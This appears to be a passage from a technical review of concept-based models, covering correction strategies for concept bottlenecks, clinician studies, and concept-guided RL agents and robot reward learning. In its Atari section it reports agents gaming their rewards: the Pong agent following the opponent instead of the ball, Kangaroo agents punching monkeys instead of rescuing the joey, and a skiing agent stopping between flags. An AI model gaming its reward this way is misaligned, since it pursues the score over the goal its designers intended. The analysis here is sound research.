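Checking the most uncertain attributes first halved the error on the bird task after 12 corrections, while random choice needed 43. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by more than 16 percentage points under the uncertainty rule and by less than 4 under random choice. The paper's headline claim is a more than tenfold reduction in error compared with random choice for the same number of corrections. Correcting every bird attribute brings the error to zero, so the ratio between two rules' errors can become arbitrarily large as the better rule's error approaches zero. The number of corrections needed to reach a given error is a more useful measure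 of human effort.

The advantage by that measure also depends on what counts as one correction. When a person supplied a whole group of related attributes at once, such as every possible wing colour, the uncertainty rule halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups, and random choice did so after 11. This comparison is more realistic for birds, since someone who looks at a wing sees its colour straight away.

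Sharing a fixed number of checks across a batch of cases worked better than giving each case the same number, because people could concentrate on the hard cases. The Sudoku models similarly left only the uncertain boards to people.

The best rule varied with the data. On photographs of skin disease, expected change did best, but it beat random choice by less than it did on birds. The error remained around 29 percent even after the program had corrected all 22 concepts. For models whose second half had been trained on predicted concepts, corrections made the skin results worse under every rule.

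### When a correction does harm

The same researchers found two problems with how earlier experiments simulated corrections. One was the common practice of setting every wing attribute to "no" when a photograph did not show the bird's wing. The researchers tried this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly. Ideally nothing should have changed, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern has black wings even when the photograph doesn't show them, so changing "black wings" to "no" makes a correct value wrong. An interface for correcting concepts therefore needs to let people leave a value unchanged.

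The other problem comes from giving every bird of a species the majority label. Most black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on majority labels tends to recognise a black tern with white underparts only if it wrongly predicts "black underparts", so an accurate correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When the researchers kept the labels for individual photographs, corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error. Even correcting the largest mistakes first, using the true labels to find them, stopped helping after about ten corrections.

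This weakens the case for the figures of 12 and 43, which come from corrections with majority labels.

### Letting one correction update the others

Most concept bottleneck models treat each correction separately. If a person confirms that a bird has white wings, the model's estimate for "white belly" doesn't change, although the two often occur together. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small network that revises the remaining concept values after each correction, leaving the person's entries unchanged. The program then uses the revised values to compute the answer and to choose the next concept to check, which avoids checking a concept that the last correction nearly settled.

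The network learns from the ordinary concept labels by training on simulated sequences of corrections, and engineers can add it to a model that is already trained. On birds, realignment reached the highest accuracy, 93.9 percent, after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, it reached 98 percent after 12 corrections instead of 19.

Singhi and colleagues also report that making the animal concepts themselves accurate took over 70 percent fewer corrections, about 16 instead of more than 60. The number of corrections needed for accurate answers fell by roughly a third. On celebrity faces, with only eight noisy concepts, the gains were small, and the basic model classified fewer than 38 percent of faces correctly even after all eight were corrected.

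Shared labels probably help here too, since a few confirmed attributes narrow down the species and the network can infer the rest from patterns in its training data. It would get some of them wrong for a bird with unusual plumage. A mistaken correction could also spread to related concepts, whereas in an ordinary bottleneck it would affect only the corrected concept. The experiments could not show whether mistakes spread, because every simulated correction was right.

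### How many concepts a person can judge

Rules for choosing concepts help only if people can answer the questions. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* tested this with 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at ten photographs. Three groups marked which concepts were present, using lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw example images for each possible answer instead of a list.

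| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People spent more time in total on a longer list but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed more of the concepts that were present.

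For the three concept groups, the last row shows how often the explanation's formula gave the model's answer when applied to the concepts people had marked. The study used only photographs for which the true concept values would give that answer, so a simulated person with perfect knowledge would have scored 100 percent. With real people's values, the score was about 64 percent. This is perhaps the clearest measure of how much a faultless simulated corrector can overstate the benefit of human help, although the participants were not experts and were reading an explanation rather than correcting a model.

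The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. Recognition had already fallen by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, and 32 was the longest list anyone had to use, so their data do not show a sudden limit at that number. The recommendation also reflects people's preferences. When people chose among explanations of different lengths, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent wanted 64. Even 32 is far below the 112 attributes of the standard bird bottleneck, whose designers can use such a long list only if they ask each person about a small part of it.

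People may also know when they are unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, 89 people each gave probabilities for all 28 groups of attributes for two birds, producing 4,984 answers. On average, they gave unlikely attributes too low a probability and likely ones too high. They often rounded to 0 or 100, perhaps to save effort. Most were reasonably well calibrated overall, though the many obvious zeros for rare colours such as purple made that easier.

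Using these answers as corrections fixed some wrong identifications but also made some right ones wrong. This happened even when the program chose each question using advance information about which answer would help most. The test was hard because about half the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong. The researchers also judged people's answers partly by what is typical of the species, so some apparent mistakes may have been accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

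The original bird labellers had a simpler way to express doubt, which was to mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These words had to be converted into numbers for the model, and changing the number for "probably" sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically.

These results suggest that checking the most uncertain concept first is not always best. A model is often uncertain because the relevant part is hidden or blurred, and then the person may be uncertain too. The language model that corrected the toy robots failed for this reason when it could not make out their knees. A better rule would consider both who is likely to know the answer and how much the answer matters. A robot that asks its user which features of a task are important needs to consider the same two things.

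### Concepts in front of doctors

The participants in these studies were mostly amateurs, and experts might do better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a concept-based system with 116 clinicians. The system checks images for features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. The clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the features behind it.

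The clinicians' average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 66.2 percent without help and 72.3 percent with the diagnosis alone. Adding the features raised it to 73.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12 percent, and their trust in the system's decisions by about 18 percent. They also agreed with the system somewhat more often when it was wrong (67.9 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent), though this could also be chance. More trust without clearly better decisions is a doubtful benefit, since showing people the concepts is partly meant to help them notice the system's mistakes.

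A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small improvement in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists were right 79.9 percent of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 percent with an explanation as well. Each judged 16 images, so the gain averaged less than half an image per person. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The explanations always came in a second round with the same images, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

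The follow-up showed only the feature that the system was most confident about, whereas the earlier study showed every feature it detected. The researchers suggest that the longer lists may have confused people, which would fit the results on capacity. But they had also improved the system and given the dermatologists fewer other tasks, so the comparison cannot separate these effects. Neither study let doctors correct a feature and see the diagnosis change, so the results bear on how many concepts an expert can usefully read but not on how much a model gains when an expert corrects it.

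## The Pong agent that watched its opponent instead of the ball

A reinforcement learning agent's rewards do not specify which features of a situation it should respond to, so the agent can score well by relying on a shortcut, as an image classifier can.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such a shortcut in the Atari game Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The researchers had built *successive concept bottleneck agents*, which compute named concepts in stages and use them to choose actions. The concepts allowed the researchers to discover the shortcut and gave them a way to correct it.

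### From the screen to a decision tree

The agent gets from the screen to an action as follows:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from these properties, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed.
3. A small neural network receives the relations, along with basic properties where they are needed, and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning trains only this part.
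4. After training, an algorithm builds a decision tree that imitates the network. The tree is a series of threshold questions that ends in an action.

> screen → objects → relations → action

In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree ends in "right" because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

A formula computes each relation, so nobody has to label screens for them, unlike in the games of Ye and colleagues. But the formulas need accurate object positions, and Delfosse's team took these from the game's memory, which made the extractor nearly perfect. To imitate a less accurate extractor, they made it miss objects 5 percent of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels at random. Agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. Real detectors may cause more trouble because they can miss the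 same object for many frames in a row.

### What the tree revealed

The Pong tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The researchers noticed that the opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent. An agent that lines up with its opponent therefore nearly always lines up with the ball.

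Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent was a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This may be a better explanation for agents that learn from images than for this one, which received object positions read from the game's memory.

The researchers then tested their agents on modified versions of the game from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games. One version hides the opponent, which keeps playing as usual. Concept agents trained on standard Pong fell to the level of random play there, and so did ordinary deep agents, which receive only the screen.

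Saliency maps, which the paper calls importance maps, had not revealed the problem with the deep agents. They marked the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily conclude that the agent was trying to hit the ball past its opponent. The maps show that an object matters to the agent's decision, but not how the agent uses it.

### Withholding the opponent

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. They also dropped concepts they considered irrelevant, such as colour. They call this *concept pruning*. The new agent won ordinary games by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned one, and it could still play when the opponent was hidden.

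The pruned agent never received the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent could not affect its play. Its score in ordinary games is more informative because it shows that an agent can play Pong well without the shortcut. The pruned agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made the ball hard for the opponent to reach.

Supplying concepts did not prevent the shortcut, since the original agent had the ball's position and distance from the paddle but still learned to rely on the opponent. The concepts did make the shortcut visible in the tree. A person who knew how Pong should be played then recognised it as a fault and withheld information about the opponent from the agent.

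In these experiments, that person was always one of the researchers, who also chose which concepts to prune in the other games. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that also uses concept bottlenecks, calls studies with people the most pressing next step to find out whether such agents are useful in practice.

How much a person withholds from the agent also matters. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that pruning the distance between the two paddles could be enough, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. When they removed all the relations and left only object properties, the neural networks did noticeably worse in just one of nine games, because a network can recompute a distance from two positions. The decision trees, which cannot easily do this, got worse in six. A network that still received the opponent's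 position could probably rebuild the pruned distance and the shortcut with it.

### Rewards built from concepts

Named concepts can also go into the reward. If g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight that a person chooses, the agent receives an extra reward of

R = Σ α_g · g

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The problem here is the game's reward, which does not match the goal in its manual.

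Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that they describe as based on the distance to the joey. With it, the agent completed the level every time, while deep agents and unguided concept agents did not complete it. More specifically, the code in the paper's appendix rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on others, with a smaller reward for moving up, so the researchers had written much of the route into the reward.

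Only the concept agent received this reward, so the experiment does not show whether a deep agent would have rescued the joey with it. Computing the reward requires object positions but not a bottleneck.

Skiing shows how a reward made of sensible concepts can go wrong. The game displays how many gates the skier has passed but gives the reward for them only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to learn which moves helped. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. Adding a reward for downhill speed corrected this. The final agent averaged −6,530 points, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for a human. The paper describes this as reaching human scores, but the agent's average is only about 83 percent of the way from the random score to the human one.

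A concept-based reward also offered a second way to fix Pong. Beginners in Pong rarely score, because the opponent returns most flat shots. To hit a difficult shot, the agent has to meet the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle, and the ball can arrive anywhere in a range of 156 pixels. The opponent misses about 78 percent of such shots, so the chance of scoring on a given try is roughly

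6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

That means about 33 tries of 60 steps each, or 2,000 steps per point. In the experiment, a random agent needed about 2,230. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball reduced this to about 820 for an agent that was starting to learn. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores for this. This remedy may be preferable when the misused concept also has a proper use, because the agent can still use the concept.

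### Scores in nine games

Each score in this table is an average over three training runs. "Guided" agents had concepts pruned and, in some games, extra rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | Concept agent, unguided | Concept agent, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
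| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that concept agents do at least as well as deep agents in all nine games and slightly better in five (Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis). This fits the results for the unguided agents, but with guidance, the Boxing score dropped well below the deep agent's, possibly because the researchers had pruned previous positions, speed and velocity from that game's concept set. This left the agent with no direct information about movement.

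The deep agents may also have been weak baselines. With older game and training settings, the same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The newer settings make the game harder by sometimes repeating the agent's last action, and the researchers also left out the common training step of limiting the size of rewards. Some averages are uncertain because each game had only three runs. The unguided Kangaroo score, for example, had a standard deviation of 1,332.

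Pruning also cut the average training time from twelve and a half hours, when the program computed relations for every object, to about seven and a half. The deep agents took almost eleven hours.

### Later tests on modified games

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test of a deep agent, which might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. Another version of Pong keeps everything visible but makes the opponent "lazy", so it stops moving after it returns the ball. This makes the game simpler, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard agents systematically do worse on simplified tasks.

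In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ordinary Pong with different kinds of input, all of which included the opponent.

| What the agent received | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole screen | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| The screen with the background blacked out | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
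| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list of named properties lost every point to the lazy opponent and did worse than the agent that received the whole screen. This is strong evidence that naming the right variables does not by itself make an agent use them.

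The agents that received images of the objects kept much more of their skill, even though those images still included the opponent. Blüml and colleagues conclude that fixing the Pong shortcut does not require symbolic concepts. They suggest that the image-processing network is biased towards relations between nearby objects, such as the ball and the agent's paddle when they meet. However, the results came from three training runs, and scores against the lazy opponent varied widely for most of these inputs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, performance still dropped sharply when the cars' behaviour changed.

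Leaving out the background also hurt agents when the game changed. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river, and agents that received only the objects scored about as well as those that received the whole screen, roughly 8,000 points. The object-only agents could learn the river's course by playing, so the list of objects gave them nearly everything they needed. When the researchers changed the river's layout, the agents without the background fell to between 2,700 and 2,930 points, while the agent that could see the river scored 6,689.

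Delfosse and colleagues had already recognised a related limit. Distances and speeds cover most of what matters in Pong, but an agent in Ms. Pac-Man has to find its way through a maze, which their relations do not describe. In settings messier than Atari games, people may not know which relations to list.

An automatic method might spot misleading correlations in place of a person. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, built a tool that tries to recover a game's rules by searching for simple formulas that predict each change in the game's memory. In Pong, the same correlation misled the tool, which used the ball's vertical speed as the speed of the opponent's paddle because this matched nearly all the data and was simpler than the true rule for following the ball. The researchers propose having the tool change the ball's speed and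 check whether the paddle's rule responds, but they had not yet added this test.

Interfering with an agent can also help people decide which of its concepts to inspect. *Prism* (2026) studies a Go-playing bottleneck agent with numbered concepts. Whenever concept C16 was active, the experimenters replaced the agent's move with a random legal one. Its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100 to 51.8 percent, although C16 was active in only 15.4 percent of positions. Doing the same for the most common concept, active in 33 percent of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Such tests identify the situations where good moves matter most, but a person still has to work out what C16 stands for.

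Testing for shortcuts has become much faster. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from object descriptions. Agents trained on 15 unmodified games again mostly did worse on modified versions. In Kangaroo, agents found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt game as in the original.

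The new version of Kangaroo can penalise punching. It can also move the ladders, which the earlier collection of modified games could not do. Moving them would be a good test of the guided agent from 2024, since its extra reward was based on a fixed route. An agent that had learned only that route would probably fail to reach the joey.

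## Teaching robots and image models what people attend to

Researchers could list the distances and speeds that matter in Pong because the game has so few objects, but nobody can list all the variables that matter for a robot working in people's kitchens. One owner may care how close a cup gets to a laptop and another whether the robot crushes a bag of chips, and neither will have written this down. But owners can show the robot what they want or compare examples of its behaviour, and the robot can try to infer which variables influence their choices.

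### When the observer and the person see different scenes

The usual way to learn from what people do is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes a person's actions and infers the reward they were pursuing. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds actions that earn it.

In their 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues argue that inferring a person's preferences from their actions goes wrong if the observer ignores how the person simplifies the scene. Suppose Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

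If ζ is the path Alice takes and R is the reward, the standard method computes

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

and assumes that she planned her path with an accurate map. Rane and colleagues infer the reward together with T̃, the person's own simplified map, which they call a *construal*:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on the damage from ignoring the construal. The resulting loss of reward on the real task is at most

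γ · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and R_max is the largest possible reward. Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how much the real probabilities of an action's outcomes differ from those the person assumes.

This bound is uninformative for a mistake like Alice's, although Rane and colleagues call it tight. Someone who is sure that an open door is locked has a Δ of 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, but the total rewards of any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20.

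Their simulations are better evidence. Simulated walkers crossed simple mazes to reach a pink or a yellow goal, and some walls contained shortcuts that a walker might overlook. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but ignored the shortcuts, so it could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only the reward confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. The program that also inferred the construal got the preference right, because the overlooked shortcuts could explain the two trips to yellow and the walker had chosen pink when it could reach it.

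That one maze was essential because, if pink had been out of reach in all three, a walker who ignored the shortcuts would have gone to yellow whichever goal they preferred. The program was also hard-coded with the only two possible construals, and Rane and colleagues accept that such a model would be inadequate in realistic settings.

Of 100 people given the same task, 70 percent identified the preference correctly in the hardest case and at least 98 percent did in the others. Their answers correlated more closely with the joint program (0.97) than with the reward-only one (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the shortcuts, then asked whether each walker had. People can evidently reason about someone else's construal when prompted, but the study doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

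### Teaching a robot arm one missing feature

Alice lacked a fact that the observer had. A robot often has the opposite problem, because the person is responding to something that the robot does not represent. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup near a laptop. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features, which is what roboticists call concepts of this kind:

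r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the state of the arm and the objects around it, each φ is the value of a feature, and each θ is that feature's weight. If the only features are the cup's tilt and its height above the table, no choice of weights will reliably keep the cup away from the laptop.

The robot looks for a missing feature when someone pushes the arm to correct it. It works out how the push changed the features it already has, then calculates the most efficient push that would have changed them in the same way. Its confidence in its list of features is

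β ∝ 1 / (‖actual push‖² − ‖most efficient push‖²)

A firm sideways shove away from the laptop might barely change the cup's height or tilt. A much gentler push would have changed those features just as much, so the robot has low confidence that they explain the shove. When its confidence falls below a set threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

A clumsy push can produce the same signal as a missing feature. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers, describes telling human error from a missing feature as an open problem.

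To teach the feature, the person gives the robot several *feature traces*, a kind of input that *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced. For each trace, they move the arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. They don't have to rate the feature's strength numerically at any position, which people do unreliably. The method assumes only that the feature never increases along the way.

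Each trace therefore contains many comparisons. A trace of 31 positions, about the average length in the experiments, provides 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value. A small neural network φ learns from these pairs. For an earlier position s and a later one s′, it assigns a probability to the correct order,

P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

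and training raises this probability. A second term in the loss pushes the starting points of all the traces towards one shared value and the end points towards another. The robot then adds the feature to its list, returns to the push that it could not explain, and uses it to set the new feature's weight.

The researchers first taught the arm six features themselves. Four traces were enough for simple features such as distance from the laptop. A more complicated feature, which discouraged the arm from passing between two objects, needed more traces, and the arm learned it only roughly. The network also trained poorly when given both positions and orientations, because of spurious correlations among them, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which also gave it a hint about what mattered.

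### What the new feature did to the reward

Bobu and colleagues compared feature teaching with a neural network that learned the reward from complete demonstrations of the task. The network received the raw positions and the features the robot already had, but had to learn the missing one from the demonstrations. When one feature was missing, feature teaching produced a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried. The network did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. According to the 2024 review, the error with taught features was about a third of the error from raw state.

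The test favoured feature teaching because the researchers had written the true reward as a weighted sum of features and then taught the robot the one it lacked. After the lesson, the robot therefore had every feature in the reward. A real person's preferences may not fit such a sum.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, where they dragged the arm with a mouse because the pandemic had ruled out sessions with the real robot. When only one feature was missing, a reward built on their teaching was still more accurate than one learned from demonstrations that experts had given on the real arm. When the robot started with no features and novices taught all of them, the advantage was no longer reliable. Errors in several features may add up, but the awkward simulator probably made the novices' traces worse than a real arm would have.

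The researchers told the participants which features to teach, whereas an owner in a kitchen would first have to realise that "distance from the laptop" was the reason for the push. The researchers also acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate some abstract features, such as comfort.

### A list of features or a learned representation

The alternative to a list is an *embedding*, a set of numbers that a network learns together, without anyone deciding what each one stands for. The review by Bobu and colleagues compares the two using a formal measure of how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's representation φ_H:

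alignment = −min_F Σ ‖F φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of values in φ_R)

F is the linear map that reconstructs the person's representation from the robot's as accurately as possible, and the sum runs over situations. The first term penalises whatever the map cannot recover. The second penalises the size of the robot's representation, which is meant to keep out irrelevant variables, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Nobody can calculate the measure for a real person, because φ_H is unknown, and the review offers no practical way to maximise it. The measure also penalises shortcuts only lightly, since a robot that represents everything the person cares about, plus one misleading variable, loses only λ.

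By this standard, a complete list of features does well. People can inspect each item, and the robot needs little data to learn the weights. But the list may leave something out, and every addition takes human effort. An embedding has a fixed size and may capture things nobody thought to list, but it may also capture the wrong things, and users generally find it harder to interpret. According to the review, though, some embeddings trained with direct human supervision can be put into a form that people understand.

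People can influence an embedding by judging which examples are alike. Similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL) uses such judgements to train embeddings for robots. Bobu and colleagues report that SIRL embeddings were usually closer to the human's representation than the raw state or an embedding trained without human input. SIRL embeddings did poorly when trained on too few judgements.

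### Ranking videos of a robot

SIRL worked with simple descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of objects. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied a related idea to camera images. Their method takes a pretrained image network and retrains its last layer, which outputs 32 numbers per image.

The person watches three videos of a robot and ranks them. If the order is A, B, C, the method treats this as a statement that B resembles A more than C does. Training then adjusts the 32 numbers to make the following probability high:

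e^−d(A,B) / (e^−d(A,B) + e^−d(A,C))

The distance d comes from *optimal transport*, which pairs the frames of two videos so that the total difference between paired frames is as small as possible. After training, the same technique supplies the robot's reward, which is higher at moments when the image more closely matches frames from a video of the task done well.

Treating a ranking as a similarity judgement is a substantial assumption. A person might rank B second because it was almost as good as A, though quite different from it, and rank C lower because it had one serious fault, though it otherwise looked almost the same as A. The method would still pull B closer to A and push C away.

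The first experiments used a simulated person, a program that ranked videos by the true reward. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects into a goal area together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the robot succeeded about 70 percent of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it succeeded about 45 percent of the time. A robot trained with a standard reward model, which learns to predict a score directly from each image, succeeded no more than about 10 percent of the time with the same 150 rankings.

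Tian's team computed their reward using ten expert demonstrations that the standard model did not have. But other image representations, combined with the same matching technique and demonstrations, did no better than the standard model, so most of the gain seems to come from the retrained representation. The reward also worked on a different make of robot arm from the one in the ranked videos, which suggests that the representation reflected the objects more than the arm. These tests were easier than working in a kitchen would be, because the program controlling the arm received exact object positions and only the reward depended on images.

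Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used a real robot arm and a real person's preferences. The arm had learned from demonstrations to pick up a cup, put a fork in a bowl and pick up a bag of chips, but it often did so in ways the user disliked, such as touching the inside of the cup. The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task. The researchers then used the learned reward to generate 200 artificial rankings and retrained the arm's controller on them.

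The table shows how often the arm behaved as the user wanted.

| Task | Before | New method, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Chips | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The savings matter because collecting 200 human rankings for one task took about a day. But each figure comes from 15 trials, so a ten-point difference is one or two trials. On the chips task, a representation trained without preferences reached 60 percent. The improvement over the arm's original behaviour is much clearer than the ordering of the methods that did well.

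### Choosing the odd one out

The robot studies fitted a representation to one task and one person's preferences, whereas Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to make image models more human-like in general. They noted that these models represent close relatives well, such as two breeds of dog, but represent broad categories much less systematically. One standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

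The human data came from a simple game in which people saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. Collecting enough of these choices to retrain a large model would be expensive, so the researchers used a teacher model to produce more:

1. They took the representation x from a large image model and fitted a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, so that similarities between the transformed representations predicted people's choices. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, to preserve the fine distinctions the model already made.
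2. The teacher sorted the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, into clusters. A program then drew sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gave a probability to each of the three possible pairs being the most alike.
4. A second model, the student, learned to give the same probabilities. Another penalty kept its weights close to their original values.

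The student's loss for one set of pictures is

Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives 0.80 to "lizard and dog", 0.15 to "lizard and fern" and 0.05 to "dog and fern", while the student gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The loss is about 0.55, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Using probabilities instead of a single right answer lets the student learn which choices are close. The teacher had itself learned from estimates of how uncertain people were.

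On new sets of objects, the teacher agreed with 61.7 percent of human choices. The maximum possible was about 66.7 percent, because people disagree with one another. The researchers then collected new judgements from 473 people to test the students. For pictures from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority choice 36 to 57 percent of the time (guessing would give 33 percent), and after training they matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people matched the majority 62 percent of the time, and the trained models could exceed this because they had learned the typical answer. The students' uncertainty also became moderately correlated with how long people took to decide.

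### Few examples and unfamiliar data

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether a more human-like arrangement of images helped the models with ordinary recognition tasks. In the hardest task, a simple classifier used the model's representation to learn each category from a single labelled picture. Across four models and ten datasets, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. One model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of pet.

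The four BREEDS benchmarks test how models handle distribution shift by drawing training and test pictures from different subgroups of the same category. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Training on the teacher's judgements improved every model on all four benchmarks. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong.

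These results are among the better evidence that human supervision of a representation can improve behaviour on tasks for which nobody supplied such labels. But BREEDS draws its categories from ImageNet, which also supplied the pictures for the teacher's judgements, so the student had already learned to place many of the test animals near their relatives. BREEDS also tests a kind of shift that knowledge of broad categories should help with, unlike the swapped bird backgrounds of Koh and colleagues, where a model has to stop relying on a misleading cue.

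The before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the human judgements. The student's teacher was a large, capable image model with those judgements built in, and some of the gain may have come from the teacher's general skill. The human judgements clearly did affect how the student grouped images. When the researchers compared one student with a baseline that lacked the human alignment, every participant agreed more with the student on the cases where the two models differed.

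Muttenthaler and colleagues note that people's similarity judgements vary between individuals and cultures and can contradict one another, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable. Their models also don't account for context. A knife belongs with a fork when someone is setting the table and with scissors when someone is hiding sharp objects from a child, but the student model gives the same similarities in both cases.

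### Comparisons with and without a name

A feature trace is also a set of comparisons, but the person decides what is being compared, so the robot ends up with a single number for "distance from the laptop". In the study by Bobu and colleagues, participants could look at a three-dimensional map of a feature they had taught and see whether it was high in the right places. A user could also set the feature's weight to zero and know roughly what the robot would then ignore.

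When a person picks the odd one out of three items, the model receives the choice but not the reason for it. Given a trout, a robin and a bat, a person may pick the trout because it cannot fly or because it lives in water. A set with a dog, a robin and a trout would separate these reasons, since someone judging by flight would pick the robin and someone judging by habitat would pick the trout. The model learns the difference only if the examples include such a set.

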